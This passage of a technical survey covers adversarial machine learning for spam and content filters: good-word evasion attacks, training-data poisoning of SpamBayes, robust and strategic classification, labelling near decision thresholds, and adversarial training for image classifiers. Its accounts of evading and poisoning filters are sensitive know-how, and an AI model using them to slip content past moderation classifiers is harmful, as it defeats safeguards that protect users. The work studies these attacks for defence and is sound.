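| None | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of these messages, about as many as naive Bayes missed when the spam was unaltered. When words were replaced with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter recovered most of the loss.

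These results rest on strong assumptions: each player knows the other's costs, the training data is clean, and the adversary believes it faces an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The adversary in the test also followed exactly the strategy the classifier was built to counter. Dalvi and colleagues explain the drop in blocked legitimate mail by noting that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate. Taken literally, their formula gives a spam probability of zero to any message that naive Bayes would have blocked and that a spammer could have disguised at an acceptable cost, so a spammer who changed nothing would get such messages through.

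Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with both sides learning from the latest mail. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers added in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail and spammers dropped them. The words then became rare in spam, and the next filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again. Filters that adapt to gradual changes in mail don't solve this problem, because they don't account for changes that depend on the filter itself.

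### What evasion cost against trained filters

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Their simulated spammer could only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocked. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (better known as logistic regression), on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. They set both thresholds to block 10% of the legitimate test mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to inconsistent labels.

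The spammer needed a median of 23 word changes to get one spam message past naive Bayes and 10 to get it past maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. When the spammer chose from the 1,000 most common words instead of 23,000 dictionary words, the median number of changes rose to 34 and 12, but the median number of test messages fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures somewhat overstate the spammer's success, because they leave out the runs in which the search failed at its first step (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy).

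Getting one message through is less useful to a spammer than having a list of words that works for many. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, counted how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
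| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The row without test messages shows the best result among several ways of guessing innocent words from public texts. Adding random dictionary words failed because they made a message look more like spam.

The maximum entropy filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of blocked legitimate mail, but it was much easier to evade once a spammer could test messages on it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to its larger weights. They scaled both filters so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. The feature most indicative of legitimate mail then had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes.

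Lowd and Meek then trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, and spammers needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it. It was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make evasion harder, but also to make the filter somewhat less accurate when nobody was attacking.

### Frequent retraining

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split 10,000 test messages in half. In the first half, they added innocent words to each spam message one at a time until it got past the original filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they restored the original message. They then added this half to the original training data, duplicating it to give it extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on the second half.

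Before retraining, the strongest attack cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.9%. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked 1.4% more spam under attack than it had originally blocked without an attack, and maximum entropy blocked 0.15% less. Retraining didn't reduce the amount of unaltered spam that either filter blocked.

These effects are large, but they are weak evidence of how the retrained filters would perform against a spammer who starts again. Lowd and Meek describe no new search for innocent words against the retrained filters, so the test is close to one with a fixed attack set. They acknowledge this limitation and say the defence works if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which they "assume (and hope!)" is the case. They also chose the number of duplicates by performance on the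 test data, which probably helped the retrained filters a little.

The experiment also isn't evidence for training on narrowly correct decisions. Each successful disguise was a mistake by the filter, and it scored only just below the threshold because Lowd and Meek stopped adding words once a message got through. Train on error would have used all of these messages if someone had reported them. A thick threshold might still help against a spammer who is testing words. The filter would narrowly block some of the test messages, and training on them could teach it the new words before any spam containing them got through. This seems plausible to me, but neither of Lowd and Meek's papers tested it.

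They also considered giving deliberately unreliable answers near the threshold, to confuse a spammer sending test messages. They doubted this would help much, because a spammer could average out the noise with more tests, and the unreliable answers would reveal that the threshold was close.

### From a thick threshold to robust training

Retraining on past attacks protects against changes that spammers have already made. Another approach is to train against the worst change a sender could make within some limit. For a linear classifier, this is equivalent to widening the threshold into a band whose width depends on the weights.

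As before, let $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and set the threshold at zero. The SVM's shortfall below a score margin of 1, called the hinge loss, is $\max(0, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle)$. Suppose a sender can change the features by any $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The loss can only grow as the score margin falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers the score margin the most:

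$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle\big) = \max\Big(0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(-y\langle w,\delta\rangle\big)\Big).$$

The most that a change of size 1 can move the score is called the dual norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$. A change of size $\varepsilon$ can move it $\varepsilon$ times as far, so the worst-case loss is

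$$\max\big(0,\, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The dual norm depends on how one measures the size of a change. For ordinary straight-line distance, it is the length of the weight vector. If size means the number of words changed, it is the largest weight, ignoring sign. This matches Lowd and Meek's rule when every change counts equally.

The ordinary hinge loss is zero once the score margin reaches 1. The worst-case loss is zero only once the margin reaches $1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the band of scores with nonzero loss widens as the weights grow. Dividing by $\|w\|_*$ gives the distance from the threshold that an example needs for zero loss, which is at least $\varepsilon + 1/\|w\|_*$. Larger weights shrink the second term but can't reduce the required distance below $\varepsilon$. Each example inside the band also adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the total loss, which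 penalizes large weights.

Applied to the innocent-word example, with $\varepsilon$ equal to two words and no word in the filter stronger than the innocent ones, the losses are:

| Score above threshold | Effect of one innocent word | Words needed to pass | Ordinary hinge loss | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 (weights doubled) | −0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
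| 1.2 | −0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2.4 (weights doubled) | −0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the message that two words can get past the filter, doubling the weights reduces the ordinary loss from 0.6 to 0.2, although the message is no harder to disguise. The worst-case loss rises. For the message that needs five words, larger weights reduce the worst-case loss, which is fine because two words can't get that message past the filter.

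Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an ordinary penalty on large weights already gives protection of this kind. Their result assumes that the changes to all the training examples together have a total size of at most $c$, and that no linear classifier separates the examples perfectly. Minimising the worst-case total hinge loss is then equivalent to minimising

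$$c\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b)\big),$$

where $b$ allows the threshold to differ from zero. (Xu and colleagues write the result with the two norms exchanged, which makes no difference to its content.) The SVM that the Tufts researchers used for spam has a squared penalty on the weights, but this gives the same solutions if the constant is adjusted to match.

The proof depends on where an adversary would use the shared budget. On a misclassified example, each unit of change in the worst direction raises the loss by the full $\|w\|_*$. When no linear classifier separates the data, at least one example is always misclassified, so the adversary can use the whole budget there and add exactly $c\|w\|_*$. If the data are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget just to bring an example into the band, so the penalised loss is only an upper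 limit on the worst case.

The shared budget describes spammers poorly. If each of 10,000 spam messages can carry two extra words, the total budget is 20,000 words. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets for each example overly conservative, because such budgets allow the worst change to every example at once. That objection is reasonable for random noise, but a spammer with a good word list can make that change to every message. An ordinary SVM penalty therefore gives some protection against evasion, but there's no reason to expect the penalty strength that works best on stored mail to be enough.

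The SVM filters in the Tufts study did best when training gave the penalty on weights little importance, but nobody was reacting to those filters. Lowd and Meek found that their filter with the stronger penalty was harder to evade, though they expected even stronger penalties to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Both results make sense if a weaker penalty is better for accuracy on stored mail and a stronger one is better for resisting evasion.

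### Ordinary mail near the threshold

Robust training covers every change up to a chosen size, while boundary-focused retraining uses mail that scores near the threshold, which may be quite unlike the mail that attackers write.

A spammer can disguise a message that scores 0.4 above the threshold by adding two innocent words, if each lowers the score by 0.3. Training on the original message, which contains none of these words, raises the weights of the words it does contain. If its score rises to 1.4 above the threshold, the spammer needs five innocent words, so the retraining has helped. But legitimate newsletters full of innocent words may also score near the threshold, and training on them makes those words count more strongly as signs of legitimate mail. If each word then lowers the score by 0.8, two are again enough to disguise the spam, even though both the spam and the newsletters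 have larger score margins than before.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this could happen in practice. Logistic regression gives the most influence to examples that the filter gets wrong or only narrowly right, while naive Bayes counts words in every message equally. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, was therefore closer to boundary-focused training than their naive Bayes filter. It was also more accurate and easier to evade with a good word list. The comparison is far from a direct test, since the two methods differ in other ways and the strength of the weight penalty made a large difference.

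### Letting outsiders write the training data

A filter that learns from incoming mail gets some of its training data from strangers. Besides disguising their own messages, attackers can send mail that makes the filter less accurate when it trains on it, which is called poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two earlier tests in which adding common words to spam reduced a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other, because the poisoned filter marked too many legitimate messages as spam.

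In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attacks on the training data of the SpamBayes filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attack messages were spam and were correctly labeled as spam in the training data, so checking labels would not have removed them. The messages contained many ordinary words, which the filter learned to associate with spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, including messages it marked "unsure". However, the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

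The rule for selecting training messages determines how easily an attacker can get messages into the training set. If the filter trains on everything, any message will be included. If it trains only on its errors, this is harder, though Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to design messages that the filter gets wrong. With a thick threshold, a message only has to score within a band around the decision threshold, which would have been easy in the spam filters with the widest bands.

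A thick threshold could also limit the damage, because copies of an attack message would stop triggering updates once they scored well outside the band. Which effect is larger probably depends on how wide the band is and how much the attacker varies the messages. Nelson and colleagues trained on all the mail in their training sets, so their results don't show which is larger.

Researchers tested two defences against attack messages planted in the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter. The first measured how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy on a small sample of mail, and rejected messages that reduced it too much. It identified every attack message meant to cause general damage and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't identify attacks meant to block one particular future message, because these had little effect on the filter's accuracy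 on existing mail. The second defence reset SpamBayes's thresholds after training. This kept the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

### Choosing a rule in anticipation

A filter's owner who knows roughly how much senders will change can allow for those changes in advance. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" responds. The Contestant changes its features if it gains more from being accepted than it loses by making the change. The Jury succeeds when its decision matches the correct label for the *original* features.

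The paper opens with the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, and families would buy books to get a place, but only if they needed fewer than 20. If the school requires 50 books, every family with more than 30 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 70, only families with more than 50 will do so. The school can therefore admit the children it wanted by requiring 20 more books than it would if nobody reacted.

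Hardt and colleagues showed that the same approach works for a broad class of costs they call separable. A separable cost is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. The Jury can then put everyone on a single scale, find the cutoff that best matches the labelled examples, and move it by the largest cost that people will accept. With enough examples, the resulting accuracy is close to the best any rule could achieve against people who respond in this way.

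For more general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change can improve, can also take more than polynomial time unless P = PLS. PLS is the class of problems that involve finding such local optima.

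Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what spammers lose by changing their posts. They report that the method was more accurate than a standard SVM even when there was little gaming and the model was substantially inaccurate. They also found that classifiers partway between their own and a standard one often balanced ordinary accuracy and resistance to gaming well.

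In the spam example, a sender willing to add two innocent words can lower a message's score by 0.6, so the filter would lower its threshold by 0.6. The school example works partly because honest families also respond. A household with 55 books, for instance, buys another 15 (the Jury's payoff excludes this cost). But people sending ordinary mail don't add words to suit a filter, so the lower threshold would block any of their messages that score within 0.6 below the old one. Boundary-focused retraining could help if it first moved harmless messages below that range without giving innocent words more weight. The filter could then lower its threshold with less over-blocking.

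## Labels and costs near the threshold, 2006 to 2025

Training on examples near the threshold can help or hurt a filter, even when senders don't react to it. The filter may improve more from a message it is unsure how to classify than from one it already classifies easily. But people may also find that message hard to judge, which makes its label more likely to be wrong.

### Asking for labels near the threshold

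The argument that such examples are informative comes mostly from uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale applied to text classification in 1994. In its usual form, the classifier picks items from a fixed pool, retrains on their labels and scores the pool again. Sculley instead had the filter decide whether to ask for a label immediately after classifying each message. With the threshold at zero and $p$ as the message's score, he tested three rules:

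| Rule | When the filter asks for a label |
|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Whenever $\lvert p\rvert < c$ |
| Logistic margin | With probability $e^{-\gamma \lvert p\rvert}$ |
| b-sampling | With probability $b/(b+\lvert p\rvert)$ |

With $b = 0.1$, b-sampling selects for labeling every message that scores 0, half of those that score 0.1, and a tenth of those that score 0.9. The fixed-margin rule never selects a message outside the band, so it would never get the labels needed to correct a filter that is confidently wrong. Sculley describes such a filter as "never in doubt, but never correct". This problem rarely caused trouble in his tests, because linear filters that learn in small steps tend to make low-confidence mistakes first.

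He ran the rules on the TREC mail of 2005 and 2006 and compared them with requesting labels at random. Requesting labels near the threshold gave the same (1-ROCA)% with as little as 10% of the labels that random selection needed, which is a much smaller share of full labelling. If random selection needed 20,000 labels to reach a given performance on the 2005 collection of 92,189 messages, the best rule might have needed 2,000. The filter also requested labels less often as it improved. With settings that produced about 3,000 requests overall, two of the rules were requesting labels for fewer than 1% of messages by the end.

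The gap between this and labelling everything is known less precisely. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports performance near that of full labelling from a small fraction of the labels. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh tested a filter that could request at most 1,000 labels on a stream of 123,100 messages, or 0.8%. At a threshold that blocked 0.63% of legitimate mail, it missed 0.04% of spam, while a commercial filter that blocked the same share of legitimate mail missed 6.64%. They didn't run the same filter with every label, so it is unknown how much more spam it missed because it skipped the other 99.2%, but the difference can't have been large when it missed only 0.04% in total.

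Sculley's paper also has a comparison that was missing from the earlier spam studies. He ran each classifier with every label available, on the same mail and the same features. The ordinary perceptron trains on error, while the perceptron with margins trains on or near error. Their (1-ROCA)% was:

| Classifier | 2005 mail | 2006 mail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| Perceptron with margins | 0.021 | 0.037 |

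This study is the best evidence from the spam literature that training with a thick threshold beats training on errors alone, at least for the perceptron. Like the earlier studies, though, it has no comparison run trained on the same number of extra messages chosen at random. It also used TREC's own labels, which the organisers had checked carefully.

### Choosing what moderators label

Another problem with random selection in content moderation is that most harmful categories are very rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. In a sample of user prompts, they found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. A moderator who read 10,000 random prompts would find about two hateful threats.

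Markov and colleagues therefore scored a large random sample of real traffic with their latest model. They picked some items for labelling at random, some from those scoring above a set value for a harmful category, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5. They then reweighted the selection to make it more varied. External annotators labelled the items, and auditors inside OpenAI checked a sample of the labels.

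They report that this approach captured up to 22 times as many harmful examples for rare categories and improved the model's performance on those categories by up to a factor of ten. These gains come from the whole mixture of selection methods, and the headline figures don't separate the effect of picking high-scoring items from that of picking items near 0.5. Picking high-scoring items may explain much of the increase in harmful examples, because it is the more direct way to find them.

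Google reported a much larger reduction in training data in 2025, for a model that enforces its advertising policies. According to thenote.app's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary of Google's post, a language model first labels the ads. Clustering then finds ads that are easy to confuse because they resemble ads with the opposite label. Experts label those ads, the model trains on their labels, and the cycle repeats. This method selects ads by their similarity to each other, so they needn't score close to the threshold, although many probably do.

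joejoe1313 (2025) gives the results in a second summary under the same title. The baseline model was trained on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. The new process used 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, and improved agreement between a 3.25-billion-parameter model and the experts by 55% to 65%. joejoe1313 concludes that labelling near decision boundaries works far better than random sampling.

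The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Google changed both the labellers and the selection of ads. A model trained on expert labels should agree better with experts, whichever ads the experts labelled. A third model, trained on about 400 randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have shown how much the selection contributed. Label quality may even be the main reason that a few hundred careful labels on confusing ads worked better than 100,000 careless ones.

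### People's mistakes cluster

Crowd workers and ordinary users make many labeling mistakes. In *Going Mini* (2009), Sculley and Cormack measured human error rates of 4%, 5% and 16% on three collections of mail. For retraining near the threshold, it matters where those errors fall, and one dataset shows this fairly directly.

In 2006 the website SpamOrHam showed visitors messages from the TREC 2005 collection, with buttons for spam, legitimate mail ("ham") and "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006). In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) took the 80,476 messages with at least two votes for spam or ham and drew two votes for each, forming two sets. Measured against TREC's labels, one set was wrong on 5,535 messages and the other on 5,512, just under 7% each. Both sets were wrong on 1,467 messages.

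If the errors had fallen at random, both votes would have been wrong on only about 380 messages. When one volunteer mislabelled a message, the chance that the other did too was 27%, roughly four times the usual rate, so some messages are hard for people to label. Volunteers also mislabelled legitimate messages more often than spam, calling 10.5% of legitimate messages spam but only 4.2% of spam legitimate. The counts don't show whether the messages that confused people also scored near a filter's threshold. Legitimate advertising that looks like spam would probably both confuse people and score near the threshold.

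This clustering seems to matter a great deal for training. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) trained leading spam filters, including recent TREC winners, on labels with two kinds of error: random flips and people's real mistakes. Both did substantial damage, and according to Cormack and Kołcz's summary, the real mistakes did more. Sculley and Cormack's remedies made the filters robust to random flips but recovered only part of the loss from real mistakes. For example, one SVM with a stronger penalty on large weights did well with random flips but only moderately with real mistakes.

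A likely reason is that random label flips cancel out. If a few newsletters are labeled "spam" by accident, hundreds of similar, correctly labeled newsletters outweigh them. But when many people mistake the same kind of newsletter for spam, the filter learns to make the same mistake.

Cormack and Mojdeh saw something similar when they used the verdicts of the commercial filter mentioned above as training labels instead of human labels, so 6.64% of the spam was labelled "legitimate". Naive Bayes trained on these labels missed only 0.29% of spam, at the same rate of blocked legitimate mail. Logistic regression missed 5.98%, so it had learned most of the commercial filter's mistakes, even though they had lowered its learning rate to make it less sensitive to noise. The two methods differ in several ways, but this is what one would expect if logistic regression's focus on difficult messages also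 makes it focus on wrong labels.

### How many updates use a wrong label

Suppose 2% of all labels are wrong, but 15% of those in a band around the threshold. If 10% of a classifier's updates come from the band and the rest from a random sample of all items, the share of updates with a wrong label is

$$0.10 \times 15\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 3.3\%.$$

If 80% of the updates come from the band, the share is

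$$0.80 \times 15\% + 0.20 \times 2\% = 12.4\%.$$

Out of 1,000 updates, 124 now push the classifier the wrong way, up from 33. These errors also occur near the threshold, where a small push can change a decision.

This is a disadvantage of training on the band compared with training on random examples, but the comparison with training on errors is different. When the classifier is right and the label is wrong, the item looks like a classifier error, so training on errors includes it. An accurate classifier makes few real errors, so wrong labels can easily account for most of the updates when training on errors.

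Take 10,000 items with 200 wrong labels, and put 1,000 of the items in the band, along with 150 of the wrong labels. Let the classifier misjudge 100 other items, 60 of them in the band. The three training rules then compare as follows:

| Training rule | Updates | With a wrong label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Train on error | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Train on or near error | 1,090 | 200 | 18% |

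The band adds 790 updates, all with correct labels. Many of these items resemble the mislabelled ones, so training on them may undo some of the damage. That would fit with Khardon and Wachman's experiments comparing noise-tolerant variants of the perceptron, which Sculley cites as showing that the perceptron with margins tolerates noise well in practice. Wrong labels near the threshold are therefore a weaker objection to thick thresholds than they first appear, provided the alternative is training on errors.

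The example assumes that people and the classifier never misjudge the same item, but sometimes they do. The wrong label then matches the wrong decision, so train-on-error training skips the item. Thick-threshold training uses it and makes the classifier more confident in its mistake. For example, if a filter narrowly blocks a legitimate newsletter and the recipient also mistakes it for spam, the next newsletter of that kind will score further above the threshold.

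Systems that treat a user's silence as agreement are the most vulnerable to this. When the user ignores a message near the threshold, these systems use the filter's own guess as the label, and the filter's guesses are least reliable there.

### Where the band should sit

Mail filters usually block only messages that are very likely to be spam. If a filter's threshold is 0.95, messages scoring just above or below 0.95 matter most. Training on messages that score between 0.4 and 0.6 may teach the filter to distinguish some of the spam in that range from legitimate mail, but the filter delivers all of those messages anyway.

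Yih, Goodman and Hulten, in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006), tested a way to concentrate a spam filter's training on higher-scoring messages. They trained a first filter on all the mail, discarded every message it scored below a cutoff, whatever its label, and trained a second filter on the rest. The discarded messages were easy legitimate mail, which the first filter would deliver correctly anyway, and very hard spam, which it could catch only by blocking too much legitimate mail. A new message goes to the first filter, and if it scores above the cutoff, the second filter decides.

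A filter scores its own training messages almost perfectly, which would have left few difficult ones to select, so Yih and colleagues split the mail into ten parts and scored each part with a filter trained on the other nine. They placed the cutoff where the first filter would have blocked about 20% of legitimate mail. They also tried the simpler method of keeping all the mail and giving each legitimate message ten times the weight of a spam message.

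The training set was 765,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled in the second half of 2005, and the test set was 150,000 from that December. At the same low rates of blocked legitimate mail, the reductions in missed spam were roughly:

| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail weighted tenfold | 18% | 10% |
| Two stages | 18% | 25% |
| Both | just over 20% | up to 40% |

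The combined method lost its advantage over two stages alone when the filter blocked less than 6% of legitimate mail. These methods improved the ROC curve itself in the region of interest, whereas Assis's shifted band achieved about what moving the threshold would have. Judging by the weights, they seem to have done so because the second filter relied less on words such as "unsubscribe" and "click". The first filter treated these words as strong signs of spam because personal mail rarely contains them, but once the easy personal mail was gone, much of the remaining legitimate mail was newsletters, which also contain them.

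The selected region was much wider than a typical band, since it ran from the cutoff up to the highest scores and included all the easy spam. Yih and colleagues also didn't test a region elsewhere, so the experiment supports training near the operating threshold but doesn't show how much worse a misplaced band would perform. Some of the gain may have come from cleaner labels. They estimated that very roughly 3% of the users' labels were wrong. A personal message marked as spam by mistake would usually get a low score from the first filter, so the two-stage method would discard it as "very hard spam".

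OpenAI selected the items that scored closest to 0.5, which has the same limitation in principle because it suits a customer who blocks at 0.5 better than one who blocks at 0.9.

### Better labels and what they cost

Using several labellers for each item is the most obvious remedy for wrong labels. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that training on labels aggregated from noisy responses can have robustness properties that are impossible without aggregation. In practice, aggregation helps less when labellers make the same mistakes. If the SpamOrHam volunteers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been wrong on about 1.4% of messages. Given how often two of them were wrong together, the true figure must lie between 1.8% and 5.5%.

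In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack paid crowd workers only 1.5 cents per rating, including commission, for about 16 seconds' work. At that price, three ratings each for 1,000 near-threshold messages would cost $45, while one rating each for all 123,100 messages in Cormack and Mojdeh's stream would cost about $1,850. Uncertainty sampling can therefore easily save enough money to pay for extra labellers on the messages it selects. Expert labels, like those Google used, cost far more per item.

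Choosing better labellers may reduce errors more than adding labellers. The 16% error rate in *Going Mini* came from workers with an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier tasks, and the 5% rate from workers with at least 98%, at the same price per rating. The messages also differed, so screening may not explain the whole improvement. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) also recommends screening, because less skilled analysts were overconfident in their labels, which makes an "I'm not sure" button of little use to them.

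Another remedy is to drop items on which labellers disagree. In Cormack and Kołcz's data, keeping only the messages on which both votes agreed would have cut the share of wrong labels from 6.9% to 2.0%, but it would also have doubled the number of ratings and discarded 10% of the messages. That trade-off is reasonable for email. In HateXplain, however, annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts, so dropping those posts would remove most of the difficult cases, and the classifier would have to decide such cases in use without having trained on them.

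Even careful recipients often disagree about whether a message is spam. Yih and colleagues found identical messages that 20%, 50% or 80% of recipients had marked as spam. Two later papers call such messages "gray mail". *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) reports that even an imperfect gray mail detector consistently improved an ordinary spam filter. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) adds a simple model of each user's preferences, which caught up to 40% more spam. A platform that must allow or prohibit each post for everybody can't personalize its decisions this way.

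A platform can make its labelling rules clearer. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to review ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. This work takes up the time of the people who know the policy best. Harmful items are so rare that annotators could agree with auditors almost all the time and still miss most of the harmful ones. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten items labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%.

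A clearer rule can also make older labels wrong. Markov and colleagues' method for detecting labelling errors could also be used to find them. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and flagged every item in the other half whose label differed from the model's prediction. If an audit of some flagged items found more than 30% mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. But if annotators misread the rule in the same way throughout the data, both models will learn the misreading and fail to flag the resulting errors.

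## Boundary-weighted training for image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Clean labels remove one risk of training near the threshold, but such training may still not make a classifier harder to evade. Image researchers tested whether it does far more closely than spam researchers had, because attacks on image classifiers are easy to automate. A program can change every pixel slightly, measure how the classifier's output changes, and repeat. Researchers can therefore search each newly trained classifier for its own weak points.

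Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could usually change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Researchers reported higher robust accuracy for several methods that concentrated on images near the boundary, but some of those gains disappeared when other researchers changed the attack.

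### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training of this kind is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most raises the loss on image $x$. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to make that worst loss small on average. For a linear filter, the inner part has an exact answer, which gives the robust hinge loss described earlier. A neural network has no such formula, so the training program has to search, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a series of small steps that each raise the loss, and moves the image back within the limit whenever it goes past. The program then updates the weights on the altered images, with their original labels.

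In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call adversarial training arguably the most common defence and credit it to papers from 2015 and 2017. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say it takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In their comparison, an ordinary network classified 95.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 87.3% correctly, and 47.0% under attack.

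### Two sources of robust error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error, the share of examples that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. In the earlier innocent-word example, if the sender can add at most two words, a spam message that scores 0.4 above the threshold counts towards the boundary error, but one that scores 1.2 above the threshold doesn't.

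Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. With $f(X)$ as the score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and $Y$ as the label ($+1$ or $-1$), it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that penalises negative and small positive values, such as the hinge loss. The first term is small when the score agrees with the label. The second is small when the altered example $X'$ scores firmly on the same side as the original. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the second term more influence.

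The second term doesn't use the label $Y$, so it can use unlabelled examples. It moves the boundary away from an example, whichever side the example is on. Wrong labels near the boundary therefore don't affect this term, but if the classifier puts an example on the wrong side, the term makes that mistake harder to undo.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which the two parts of the error conflict. A single feature runs from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move every example into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every example the same label is wrong half the time, but changing an example never changes its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

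The conflict between robustness and accuracy is milder on real images. Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on a small network increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a larger network with $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES reached 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, against 47.0% for standard adversarial training, but was 2.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. *THAT* (2021) pointed out that with many classes, the ones with almost no probability dominate the second term of the TRADES loss. A filter that only blocks or allows content has just two classes, so it doesn't have this problem.

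### A thick threshold measured in distance

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ for every image. Ding and colleagues showed why this can fail for images near the boundary. If a change of size 2 changes an image's predicted class and $\varepsilon$ is 8, training lowers the loss at distance 8, which may leave the boundary at distance 2.

Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works with each image's own distance $d_\theta(x,y)$, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong. It minimises

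$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x,y),$$

where $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ sets the balance. This is very close to training on or near error, with $d_{\max}$ as the edge of the band. The difference from the spam filters is that $d_{\max}$ is a distance, so larger weights alone can't satisfy the requirement.

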